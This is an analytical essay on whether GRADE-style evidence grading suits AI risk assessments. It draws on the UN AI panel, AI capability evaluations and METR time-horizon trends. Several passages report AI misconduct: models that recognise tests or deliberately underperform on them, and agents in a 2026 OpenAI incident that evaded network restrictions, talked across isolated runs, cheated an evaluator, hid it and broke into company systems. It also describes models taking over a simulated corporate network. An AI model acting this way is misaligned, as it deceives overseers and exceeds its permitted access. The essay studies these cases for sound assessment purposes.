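A developer that writes a system card chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. Reviewers of antidepressants could find missing trials because the US Food and Drug Administration had a register of trials. Assessors of AI have no similar register of developers' tests. They also can't assume that the bias is in one direction, as it usually is with drug companies. A developer may exaggerate a model's abilities because it wants to impress customers, or play down a danger because it wants to avoid regulation.

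Outside assessors can help if a company gives them access. The UN panel points out that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some checks, such as searching a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, require deeper access.

Access does not solve the problem if the assessors cannot publish what they saw. Suppose a developer lets an outside team examine its internal data, and the team concludes that a new model could not help anyone build a weapon. The developer then redacts most of the supporting evidence because rivals could use it. Readers would have the conclusion without most of the observations behind it, which is close to what Schünemann and colleagues call expert opinion. A second team with the same access could test the first team's judgment without making the data public. If no one does this, a panel citing the conclusion would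 be relying on the first team's reputation.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Developers and government institutes run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under set conditions. The UN panel lists several reasons to doubt the results. A model may have memorised the answers if they were in its training data. Older tests have become too easy, so they no longer distinguish between the best models. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. Agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to test than models that only answer questions. The results also go out of date quickly. On a benchmark designed to be especially hard, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

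Test awareness is a more serious problem. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The UN panel adds that a model could underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, either on human instructions or by its own choice.

Medical researchers hide who is getting the drug because patients and doctors behave differently when they know. AI evaluators have a worse version of this problem, because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, repeating the test will produce the same reassuring result.

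Signs that a model suspects a test don't prove that it is behaving differently, since it can raise the possibility and then act as it would have otherwise. Suppose a model considers the possibility in 95 of 100 test runs. Evaluators could compare its behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the other five, but five runs are too few to reveal much. They would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it nearly always does, its suspicion during tests is little evidence that it can distinguish them from ordinary use.

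A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens some findings much more than others. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected the test. If a model fails, or behaves well throughout, that is much weaker evidence, because it may have acted differently after detecting the test. Evaluations are therefore better at establishing that a capability exists than at ruling one out, and they are weakest at predicting how a model will behave once people are using it.

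### An incident as evidence

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had directed the individual steps. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel drew on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The brief gave no probability for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations.

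This incident happened on real systems, so it proves that the behaviour is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is. The colonoscopy study gave a rate of injury because the researchers knew how many people had had the procedure, whereas an incident report has no such denominator. The panel rightly declined to estimate probabilities, but it also said in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a strong conclusion to draw mainly from one case.

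Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the case the panel chose and to how the panel interpreted it. They argue that the panel presented a familiar failure of corporate security and oversight as a technical problem with the model. They also dispute the use of the agents' written reasoning as evidence. For instance, the panel wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context, and that nobody should infer intentions from it.

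They are right that the text is poor evidence of a motive. The panel itself had written in July that a model's stated reasoning is useful only if it is faithful to what the model is doing. But the objection doesn't affect most of the brief, since the break-ins happened however one reads the messages. If agents write out a plan and then carry it out, the text also helps investigators reconstruct events, whether or not there is any intention behind it. A company's carelessness and a model's bad behaviour can both cause the same incident. The panel's press release mentions both, and describes neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson.

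Data on more incidents would help to separate these explanations. The panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. The databases of the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collect cases from many places, but they can include only those that somebody noticed and reported. A rising count may mean more failures, more use of AI or more reporting.

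### Forecasts and other expert judgment

Both bodies turn to experts for questions about the future. In their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present specific scenarios and forecasts. The UN panel compares a wide range of economic predictions. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. At the high end, full automation raises output about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

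The survey behind the disputed 1.2% figure asked economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Its organisers found that most of the disagreement was about how the economy would respond to a given rate of AI progress, with much less about the rate itself. A panel could use that finding, because it shows which research would narrow the range. Numerical forecasts can also be checked later. But a median gives every respondent equal weight, and the UN panel does not report how well the respondents did on questions whose answers are already known, the test on which Cooke's method is based.

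### Funding ties and the panel's independence

Tony Oweke, who once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. UN panel members promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. WHO's rules for guideline panels also cover financial interests and bar anyone with a major conflict of interest. The UN panel's July report lists its members' names and countries, but not their employers or financial interests. It does name the panel's donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund.

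On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident, the news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN then acknowledged conflicts of interest.

Such ties don't show that the panel's findings are wrong. The brief was not flattering to OpenAI, so donors protecting their investments would not explain it well. But a funder can favour a particular problem and influence which risks get attention without changing any conclusions. Readers could judge this better if the panel published each member's interests and any subjects the member had stepped back from.

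Members have intellectual interests too. The panel's figure of more than 1,000 languages that are ready for AI but poorly served comes from a preprint that panel member Anna Korhonen co-wrote. The panel also warns that concentrated computing power creates a risk of authoritarianism, citing an article by another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, and a popular book. Experts will cite the research they know best, and some of it will be the best available. At WHO, a separate team reviews the evidence so that panel members do not have to judge their own work.

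## Applying GRADE to claims about AI

GRADE ratings concern the effect of an intervention compared with an alternative. Some claims about AI fit this form, such as the claim that a tutoring program raises test scores, but many do not. "This model can break into a company network" describes an ability, and a forecast that models will soon handle month-long projects extrapolates a trend beyond the available data.

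| Type of claim | Example | What GRADE needs but the claim lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of use | Students learn more with an AI tutor | Nothing |
| Present capability | A model can take over a hardened network | Usually a comparator |
| Trend | The length of task that models can complete will keep doubling | Data on the period in question |
| Unprecedented harm | People permanently lose control of an AI system | Any observed case |

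The ratings given here for a tutor trial, a hacking test and a trend are only illustrations of how GRADE's rules would apply.

### A trial of AI tutors

The Turkish trial that the UN panel cited tested two AI tutors for mathematics, an ordinary chatbot and a version designed to give hints.

Suppose a panel asks whether such tutors, added to ordinary teaching, help students learn. The evidence from the trial starts at high certainty. Students know whether they have a tutor, but this does little to bias the results of a mathematics test with definite answers.

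The choice of outcome matters more. Both tutors raised scores on practice problems, but students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse on a later assessment. Practice scores are a surrogate for learning, much as a regular heartbeat was a surrogate for survival. A panel that looked only at practice scores could have reported, with high certainty, that the ordinary chatbot helped. The panel should therefore treat later performance as a critical outcome and rate it separately.

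The panel would also have to decide how widely the result applies. University students may use a chatbot differently from school pupils, so the panel would probably rate down one level for indirectness if its question covered both. If further trials gave conflicting results, the panel would rate down again for inconsistency, unless it could explain the conflict, for example by separating supervised from unsupervised use.

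A claim limited to these two tutors and to similar schools could keep a high or moderate rating, depending on the confidence interval and on how many students missed the later assessment. That rating might not last, because companies replace their AI models within months, sometimes without renaming the product, whereas a drug is the same molecule five years after its trial. Once schools can no longer get the version that was tested, the evidence is indirect and can drop a level, even if the trial was sound.

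Whether it should lose that level depends on why the tutor worked or failed. A newer model might explain fractions better. But if students did worse because the chatbot had done the work for them, a more capable one might do even more of it. Regulators don't demand a new efficacy trial each time the strains in influenza vaccines change, which happens in most years. A panel could likewise accept a short study comparing the old tutor with the new one, provided the panel knew which features had produced the original effect.

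Reviewers of medical software already use GRADE without adapting it. *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025) is the plan for a review of programs that advise clinicians in poorer countries. The reviewers will initially rate evidence from randomized trials as high certainty and evidence from other studies lower. They also plan to check the other studies with tools like ROBINS-I, which could penalise those studies twice for confounding, once in the starting rating and again in the check.

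### A break-in at a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had OpenAI models attack it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that each model began on a computer attached to the network, with no login, and had to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the research division's main administrator account. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, this one had no deliberately planted weakness.

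The institute had no control group, but the evidence can still start at high certainty because, as in the colonoscopy study, the outcome hardly ever happens by itself.

The main risk of bias comes from a misconfigured router, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This flaw is serious for a claim about breaking in from outside, but hardly matters for a claim about an attacker who already has a foothold. The institute will test the two starting points separately in its next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the results, because the network was new and the models had no internet access.

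Other errors probably made the models look weaker than they are. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the results, which the institute calls "a floor, not a ceiling". GRADE allows evidence to be rated up when the likely bias works against the finding. This rule suits capability tests well, because evaluators can easily miss an ability a model has but can hardly draw out one it lacks. For the same reason, a failed attempt deserves a lower rating than a success, since GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

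The institute's result can be checked for inconsistency against tests by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could not break into fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and the router error may have helped the model in the institute's test. Both are plausible explanations for the different results, but nobody has tested them. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, so this easier test barely separated two models that performed very differently on Zero Energy.

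Indirectness depends on how much the test conditions differ from those the claim covers. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI defender to notice an intruder and respond. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked one standard Windows protection for stored passwords. Some of these differences could make a real company harder to attack, and others could make it easier, since it has more ways in. The lack of defenders makes Irregular's evasion results relevant. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on those tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its other gains did not extend to avoiding detection.

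To judge imprecision, raters need to count runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes out of 12 give a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 100% for the true success rate on the single network tested. They give very little information about other networks, just as measuring one patient's blood pressure 12 times gives a precise figure for that patient but very little information about anyone else.

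Publication bias is difficult to judge without a register of tests, though the institute did publish a model's failures alongside its successes. Evidence held by companies is a greater worry. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

With all this taken into account, the same 12 runs support three quite different ratings.

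| Claim about GPT-6.2 Astra | Certainty | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| It can take over this network from a foothold inside | High | Success in every run, on a new network with no planted weakness |
| It can take over hardened company networks from outside | Low | One unusual network; router error |
| Members of the public can use it to take over defended company networks | Very low | The same problems, plus missing safeguards and defenders |

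Most of the effort goes into wording the claim, as it does when a panel writes a PICO question. OpenAI had helped by defining "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability, before the test. One criterion is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The institute thinks its results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. A definition fixed in advance serves the same purpose as a GRADE threshold, although people could still disagree about what counts as "hardened".

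A finding that a model can do something also stays relevant longer than a trial of the model's use, because the old model can still do it and newer models may well be more capable. But a finding that models cannot do something may no longer be true after the next release.

### A machine-learning review that adapted GRADE

Researchers also claim that one AI method works better than another. These claims have a comparator, so GRADE ought to suit them. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) applied an adapted version of GRADE to 2,289 studies of routing, in which an AI system saves computing power by sending each input to only some of its parts, or to one of several models or agents. It kept GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down, and rated the evidence for every comparative performance claim as low or very low. It rated the evidence for descriptive findings,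 such as which kinds of routing are most common, as moderate or low.

The comparative ratings are low partly because the studies used different benchmarks and measures, so Mai and colleagues could not pool effect sizes. Instead they counted how often each type of method had beaten a baseline, which the method's developers had usually chosen. For example, developers whose method skips part of a model's computation compare it with the full model, so they are almost bound to report a saving. The early streptokinase trials had a milder version of this problem with comparators.

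Mai and colleagues had no standard tool for judging risk of bias in such studies, so they built one. They rated 51% of the studies with an empirical comparison at low risk and 38% at high risk. These ratings look too generous, because the overall judgment leaves out two problems that the tool records. Only a quarter of the studies reported repeated runs or a measure of variation, and 95% of those built on pretrained language models did not address whether test answers had leaked into the training data.

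The review also shows how much the starting level matters. Mai and colleagues write in their methods section that comparative claims start at low certainty, but in the note to their table of ratings, everything starts at high. The best-supported comparison concerns methods that blend the outputs of several parts of a model. Developers of these methods report better quality more often than developers of standard routing do, and computing savings less often. Mai and colleagues rate this comparison low, with risk of bias and indirectness as the main problems, which is the rating it would get if it started at high and lost two levels. If it had started at low, it would have ended at very low with all the other comparisons, and the ratings would not have separated the claim that held up in every sensitivity analysis from those that did not.

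They found that studies in named journals or conferences reported better quality in 78.8% of cases, compared with 73.5% of preprints. The gap is small, but it suggests that a review limited to published papers would have produced slightly more favorable results.

### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have each model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form:

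chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever b is. If b were 1, a model with a 24-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6 hours, but only 20% of those that take 96 hours. A 24-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably complete three eight-hour days of work.

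According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AI time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in 2026, which is a doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the trend with tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

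The trend is a model in Brozek and colleagues' sense, so raters should assess its inputs and its structure separately. The most important input is the human times. Most of the tasks behind the original estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. Human data are therefore likely to be scarcest for the long tasks that matter most in assessing the newest models.

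The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in an earlier update, its estimate of the pace of progress rose a lot, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

The standard version of the method gives every AI model the same value of b. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 software tasks, supports the idea that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. But the relationship has a kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which a single smooth curve cannot follow. Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Human hours are a good scale for the length of a task, but a doubled horizon doesn't show that a model has become twice as capable.

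The trend has a mixed record as a predictor. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Extending that trend would have predicted far less than tenfold growth. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before the November update. That rate means eightfold growth a year, which is much closer. METR changed the tasks in between, so neither comparison is exact.

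Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in the forecast. If the length of task that models can complete starts at 24 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 240 hours after one year and 2,400 after two. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 79 hours after one year and 260 after two. A panel asking whether models would manage a 1,000-hour project within two years would get opposite answers from the two rates.

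The evidence is also indirect for most kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the three measures on which progress has sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. Some of METR's newer tasks call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

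Raters could reasonably give moderate certainty to the claim that horizons on checkable software tasks have recently doubled in well under seven months. Low certainty seems right for the claim that this pace will last another year, because the past seven-month trend did not hold. The claim that AI is improving at this rate in work generally would get a rating of very low certainty.

### Harms that have never happened

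Someone might predict that within five years an AI system will attack a country's power grid and leave the whole country without electricity for a week, or that an AI system will permanently escape human control. Neither event has happened, but the evidence for them is very different. Human hackers cut off electricity in part of Ukraine in 2015, though only for hours, and Zero Energy provides evidence about some of the skills involved. A permanent loss of control has no such precedent, so the case for it rests on experiments, incidents such as the one at OpenAI, theoretical argument and forecasts.

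Under GRADE's usual rule, both claims would get the same rating. Without trials, the evidence starts at low, and indirectness alone is enough to reduce it to very low, the bottom rating. A claim with one serious weakness can therefore get the same rating as a claim with five. Nearly every claim about an unprecedented harm would be rated very low, so a government could not use the ratings to decide which to investigate first. Methods for grading hazards are a little more useful, because they sometimes let reviewers call something a suspected hazard based on a mechanism for harm.

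"Very low certainty" also means that the evidence is too weak to show how likely the event is, so the rating is no more reassuring than alarming. Yet readers might take "very low" to mean a very small risk, much as labelling the evidence for eye protection as low-quality made people think less of eye protection.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Assessors trace the steps by which a feature of an AI system could lead to harm in society. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. This lets a government compare risks even when the evidence for all of them has the same rating.

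The bands can become very wide, however. If a harm requires three steps, and assessors can say only that each has a probability between 10% and 100%, the probability of all three could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. The steps may also be connected, since a system capable of one may be more capable of the next. And assessors can't check the final figure against a record of past catastrophes, the way an engineer can check a pump's estimated failure rate against past failures.

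Raters could recover some of GRADE's usefulness by grading each step instead of the outcome. For the blackout, they might rate the evidence that a model can take over certain networks as moderate, and the evidence that it can avoid the operators' attention as low. For a permanent loss of control, they would rate most steps very low. Both claims would still be rated very low overall, because GRADE uses the rating of the weakest critical part for the whole. Raters would therefore have to report the separate ratings beside the overall one to show the difference.

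### Which parts of GRADE carry over

GRADE works much as usual for claims about the effects of using AI, as long as each rating names the model version. For claims about AI capabilities and trends, raters can keep most of GRADE's domains but must redefine what to look for in them.

| Part of GRADE | Effect of use | Present capability | Trend | Unprecedented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Carries over | Redefine: success can start at high without a control group | Redefine: start from the certainty of the inputs | Fails: too close to the bottom |
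| Risk of bias | Carries over | Redefine: leaked answers, set-up errors, weak attempts to draw out the ability | Redefine: flawed tasks, assumptions behind the curve | Redefine: assess the assumptions at each step |
| Inconsistency | Carries over | Carries over, between evaluators and test environments | Redefine: compare measures and ways of fitting the curve | Fails: no outcomes to compare |
| Indirectness | Carries over, but changes with each new model | Carries over: safeguards, defenders, realism | Carries over: kinds of work not tested | Fails: serious for every claim |
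| Imprecision | Carries over | Redefine: count environments as well as runs | Redefine: vary the doubling time | Fails: no measured effect |
| Publication bias | Carries over | Redefine: unpublished and redacted company tests | Redefine: models and tasks left out | Redefine: unreported near misses |
| Reasons to rate up | Carry over | Redefine: success despite limits on time, budget or help | Fail: a steep trend is not a more certain one | Fail: no measured effect |

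## Whether AI assessments should adopt formal grading

GRADE works for some claims about AI but not for others, so an international assessment would gain little by adopting the whole method. It could still grade some of its claims or borrow a simpler scale from another field. Whether either is worth doing depends on how much the ratings would help readers and on what companies and governments would do with them.

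### What ratings would add

Readers of the current assessments often can't tell strong findings from weak ones. In the summary of its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI systems in automated chemistry laboratories "have demonstrated" a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. It adds that AI "may have reduced" the work of screening research papers by roughly 60% in some settings. An official who reads only the summary can't know whether the "may" reflects weaker studies or a more cautious drafter.

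Explicit ratings also make judgments easier to challenge. Readers can spot the conflicting starting levels in Mai and colleagues' review of AI routing because the reviewers published their rules, whereas no one could check the rule behind a vague phrase. Ratings would not produce agreement, since even experienced reviewers often disagree when they apply GRADE to their own material. But two teams that disagreed would have to say which weaknesses they had counted and how much weight they gave each one.

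Supporters also argue that an outside check protects an assessment's credibility, though there is less evidence for this. WHO staff found their committee's approval useful for answering complaints, but nobody seems to have tested whether it made governments trust WHO more. A better precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, scandals followed the panel's fourth assessment. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures and recommended a common way of describing uncertainty, which the IPCC took into account in its next two assessments.

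The UN's AI panel may need such a check even more. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. The resolution that created the panel also did not specify how the panel would make its own rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states sets the rules for conflicts of interest and report approval.

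### What ratings would cost

A standard WHO guideline can take up to two years and an IPCC assessment six or seven, while the AI panel has to report every year. The panel could save time by skipping systematic reviews and rating the studies its members already know. But a formal rating of hand-picked studies could mislead readers more than a vague phrase does, because it would appear to rest on a systematic search.

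The ratings might also be of little use to readers, since nearly every claim about an unprecedented harm would get "very low". An assessment could leave such claims unrated, but then they might seem less important. Something similar has happened at the IPCC, which expects key findings to carry standard uncertainty terms. *Uncertainty* describes how this pushes aside knowledge that is hard to express in those terms, such as anthropological studies and Indigenous knowledge. The fourth assessment left out the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets, although it noted the omission. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know about that possibility, however uncertain it is.

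The most serious objection is that interested parties will use low ratings to block action. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence, and at the 2021 meeting Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly questioned wording that did not follow the IPCC's scale. They objected to "unequivocally", for example, and accepted it only after the meeting had narrowed the sentence to the atmosphere, ocean and land. In the published examples, the authors kept most of their meaning, so the visible harm was mainly delay. There is probably hidden harm too, because some authors leave contentious findings out of the summary in advance.

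The AI panel's reports do not need government approval, so delegates cannot stall them in this way. But a lobbyist can still quote a "very low certainty" rating to a legislator.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher at Stanford, and 16 colleagues called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks and can make evidence harder to get.

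Their main reason is that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly prejudiced statements than about its subtler biases. And a record without disasters can create false confidence. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes in nine flights are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in three.

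Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more proof to delay regulation. They see the same argument in the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote in 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and the governor vetoed it. No assessment had graded that evidence, so opponents of regulation can evidently make this argument without ratings.

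Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation covers how developers work, for instance by making them register models, report incidents or pay for outside risk assessments. Poor evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United Kingdom and the United States one each.

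They also found that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article had company ties that it did not list. The article later gained a note that some affiliations were missing, without listing them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument was wrong.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 2024 article called for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy, and it also supported incident reporting and a study of transparency requirements. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can sometimes justify delay. The two sides still disagree about how far to trust the present evidence when a rule is expensive.

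Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI has ways to produce and summarise evidence but none for reaching scientific consensus. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to try some cheap experiments, including a year-round working group and public debates with surveys before and after. One reason for caution about the venue, given by Casper and colleagues, is that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage such conflicts of interest. He also concedes that the IPCC's search for consensus may have led it to play down extreme outcomes, the subject on which AI experts disagree most. A survey would avoid this problem because it can report disagreement without resolving it.

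GRADE allows weak evidence to be used in health policy, as WHO's strong recommendation of rapid HIV tests shows. Bommasani instead describes it as a system that determines which evidence is eligible, which is the kind of barrier Casper and colleagues fear. An AI assessment that used ratings would need to explain prominently that a low rating does not make evidence ineligible. It should also rate claims of safety by the same rules as claims of danger. If the evidence that AI could cause mass casualties is very weak, the evidence that existing safeguards would prevent them may be no better, and a lobbyist who quoted one rating would have to address the other.

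### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make important decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. UN News (2026) explains the problem slightly differently, as a risk that the technology will have moved on by the time the evidence is available. These problems are separate, since a government might still have time to act but know only about last year's models.

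Separating the certainty of evidence from the decision, as GRADE does, solves part of the problem. A government that treats low certainty as one consideration among several can act before certainty rises. At the launch of the panel's report, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News. He could give that advice without pretending that the evidence was strong, and the panel did not have to endorse his advice when describing the evidence.

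How much this helps depends on the cost of acting. Suppose experts can say only that a measure has between a 1% and a 20% chance of preventing a $5 billion loss next year. Its expected benefit is then between $50 million and $1 billion. A reporting rule that costs $10 million is worthwhile anywhere in that range. A ban that costs $500 million may not be, and the government needs better evidence to find out. The example assumes that the measure's effect is roughly known, but the panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and finds that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured.

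Separation does not keep evidence from going out of date, so assessors need new data soon after each release. The panel suggests tracking how systems behave with real users. Some of the process rules that Casper and colleagues propose would make this easier.

### Four other ways to express confidence

**The IPCC's two scales.** *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how report authors should describe certainty. They first judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these they choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, without a fixed formula. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two terms and give no confidence level.

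Confidence is not a probability. Authors express probability on a separate likelihood scale, normally only when their confidence is high or very high.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

For each key finding, the authors must also write a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe effects. They also suggest that each author write down their view before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident.

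This approach suits AI better than GRADE in one respect, because it counts theory, models and knowledge of mechanisms as evidence. It treats evidence as most robust when several independent lines agree, but experts may agree because they have read the same few papers. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of later IPCC reports, cites criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* cites research in which people turned such words into widely different numbers. Printing the percentages beside the likelihood terms would help, but the confidence levels have no percentages.

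A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish a claim from the confidence it deserves. For example, if a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the prediction deserves 95% confidence.

Barrett and colleagues tested numerical confidence ratings on part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The argument had seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the whole would require 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, the total would be only 48%. These figures assume that the components are independent, and a claim supported by several separate arguments could merit higher confidence.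 Barrett and colleagues still doubt that developers can reach such high figures, and recommend that outsiders search each case for flaws. They also used language models in place of the experts who supply the probabilities. This makes the numbers easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

**Scored forecasts.** A forecaster gives a probability for an event that will clearly either happen or not by a set date. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. After enough questions, the scores show whose forecasts deserve weight, much as seed questions do in Cooke's method.

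Scoring forecasts works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none of them happens. That result is 82% likely if the forecaster is right, but still 36% likely if the true chance of each is 5%.

A living review has a fixed schedule for new searches and a rule for when to revise a finding. The UN panel has promised progressive updates and thematic briefs, but its July report gives no such schedule or rule. A living review costs more each year than a single report, and older versions keep circulating. It also has to be combined with one of the other methods, because updating a vague finding doesn't make it more precise.

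The next table applies all four to the UN panel's finding on the length of tasks AI can complete. The ratings and probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Method | How the finding might read |
|---|---|
| As published, in paraphrase | In one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If this continues, agents will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks. |
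| IPCC scales | The length of software tasks that leading agents can complete has grown exponentially (medium evidence, high agreement, medium confidence). It will keep growing at this pace for another year (limited evidence, low agreement). |
| Safety case | This agent cannot complete a harmful software project that would take a skilled person a month (68% confidence, to be reviewed in three months). |
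| Scored forecast | By 1 July 2027, METR will have reported a time horizon of at least 100 hours for a publicly available model (70%). |
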